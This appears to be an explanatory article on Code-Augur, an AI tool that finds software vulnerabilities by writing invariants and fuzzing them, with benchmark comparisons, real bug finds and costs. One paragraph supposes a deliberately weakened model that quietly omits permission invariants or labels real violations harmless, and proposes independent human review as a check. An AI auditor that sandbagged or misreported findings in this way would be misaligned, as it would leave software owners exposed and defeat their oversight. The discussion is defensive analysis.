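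Code-Augur first works out what an attacker could control and what the program needs to protect. It then examines the code piece by piece. If a piece looks unsafe, it flags a possible vulnerability. Otherwise, it writes the reason the piece looks safe into the code as an invariant. A fuzzer, a program that generates huge numbers of unusual inputs, then tries to break each invariant. If the fuzzer breaks one, an AI agent decides whether the input exposed a real vulnerability or the invariant was too strict. Before reporting a vulnerability, Code-Augur must supply an input that reproduces it.

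The researchers compared Code-Augur with Claude Code and with Atlantis, the winner of a US government competition for automated security tools. They tested the tools on known flaws from that competition and on others disclosed between February and April 2026. The table gives the results when all three ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Tool | Known competition flaws found | New flaws found in the same projects | Known 2026 flaws found | New flaws found in the same projects |
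|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Augur | 33 of 39 | 26 | 8 of 24 | 50 |
| Claude Code | 32 of 39 | 12 | 10 of 24 | 26 |
| Atlantis | 25 of 39 | 11 | 9 of 22 | 20 |

Code-Augur's advantage over Claude Code came entirely from finding new flaws. About 38% of all its finds came from broken invariants, which suggests that stating and testing assumptions helped. But it missed two-thirds of the known 2026 flaws, so a clean result is still weak evidence that a program is safe.

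In a separate search, Code-Augur found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in seven widely used projects, and the maintainers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them. Several involved access control, including two ways around the permission rules of a networking tool called chisel.

An invariant can remain useful after the audit. For gpsd, software that reads data from GPS receivers, Code-Augur generated the invariant that the number of visible satellites never exceeds 184, the capacity of the program's satellite list. The fuzzer broke this invariant with a false satellite count. The developers had first fixed a related bug in only one of the places that used the count, and rechecking the invariant showed that the problem remained. Further fixes took four months.

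The developers later had to enlarge the list because one type of receiver can genuinely report 230 satellites. A proof that the count never exceeded 184 would therefore have established the wrong property.

Luo and colleagues did not test Code-Augur on deliberately planted vulnerabilities or with a deliberately weakened model. A weakened model might never write an invariant about permissions, and the fuzzer can't break an invariant that doesn't exist. The model might also classify a real violation as harmless, because Code-Augur uses the same model to write invariants and to classify violations.

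Customers could reduce both risks by reading the list of invariants, adding any that are missing, and having someone independent judge the violations. An ordinary review offers no such list, so a customer cannot see what the reviewer failed to consider. Still, a few hours of fuzzing without a violation does not prove that an invariant always holds.

### What the evidence costs

Code-Augur cost an average of $45 per audit with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about $2 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with public weights. Claude Code cost $16 and $0.30 with the same two models. Each audit could take up to four hours. At these prices, most software projects could afford testable invariants, though people still have to read the results.

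Proofs have traditionally taken far more work. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that controls the rest). In 2009 its developers completed a proof that about 8,700 lines of code matched their specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years and assumed that the compiler and the hardware were correct. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs, so a similar proof should take much less labour today. But people still have to decide what the software should do, and a new version may need a new proof.

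Proofs are most practical for small, critical components that rarely change, such as kernels and encryption code. They are also practical for ruling out some flaws that look the same in every program. For example, no program should use memory after releasing it, so no project needs its own specification for that rule. The compiler for the programming language Rust rejects ordinary code that breaks it. Programmers can switch off some of the compiler's protections in sections marked "unsafe", so an auditor can concentrate on those sections.

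Missing permission checks are harder to rule out because every company has its own rules about who may do what. Proving that a large web application always follows them would take a lot of work, and the rules may change every month. A company could instead send every request for sensitive data through one small module, prove that the module enforces the rules, and block all other routes to the data. An AI reviewer that ignored missing permission checks elsewhere in the application could then do much less harm.
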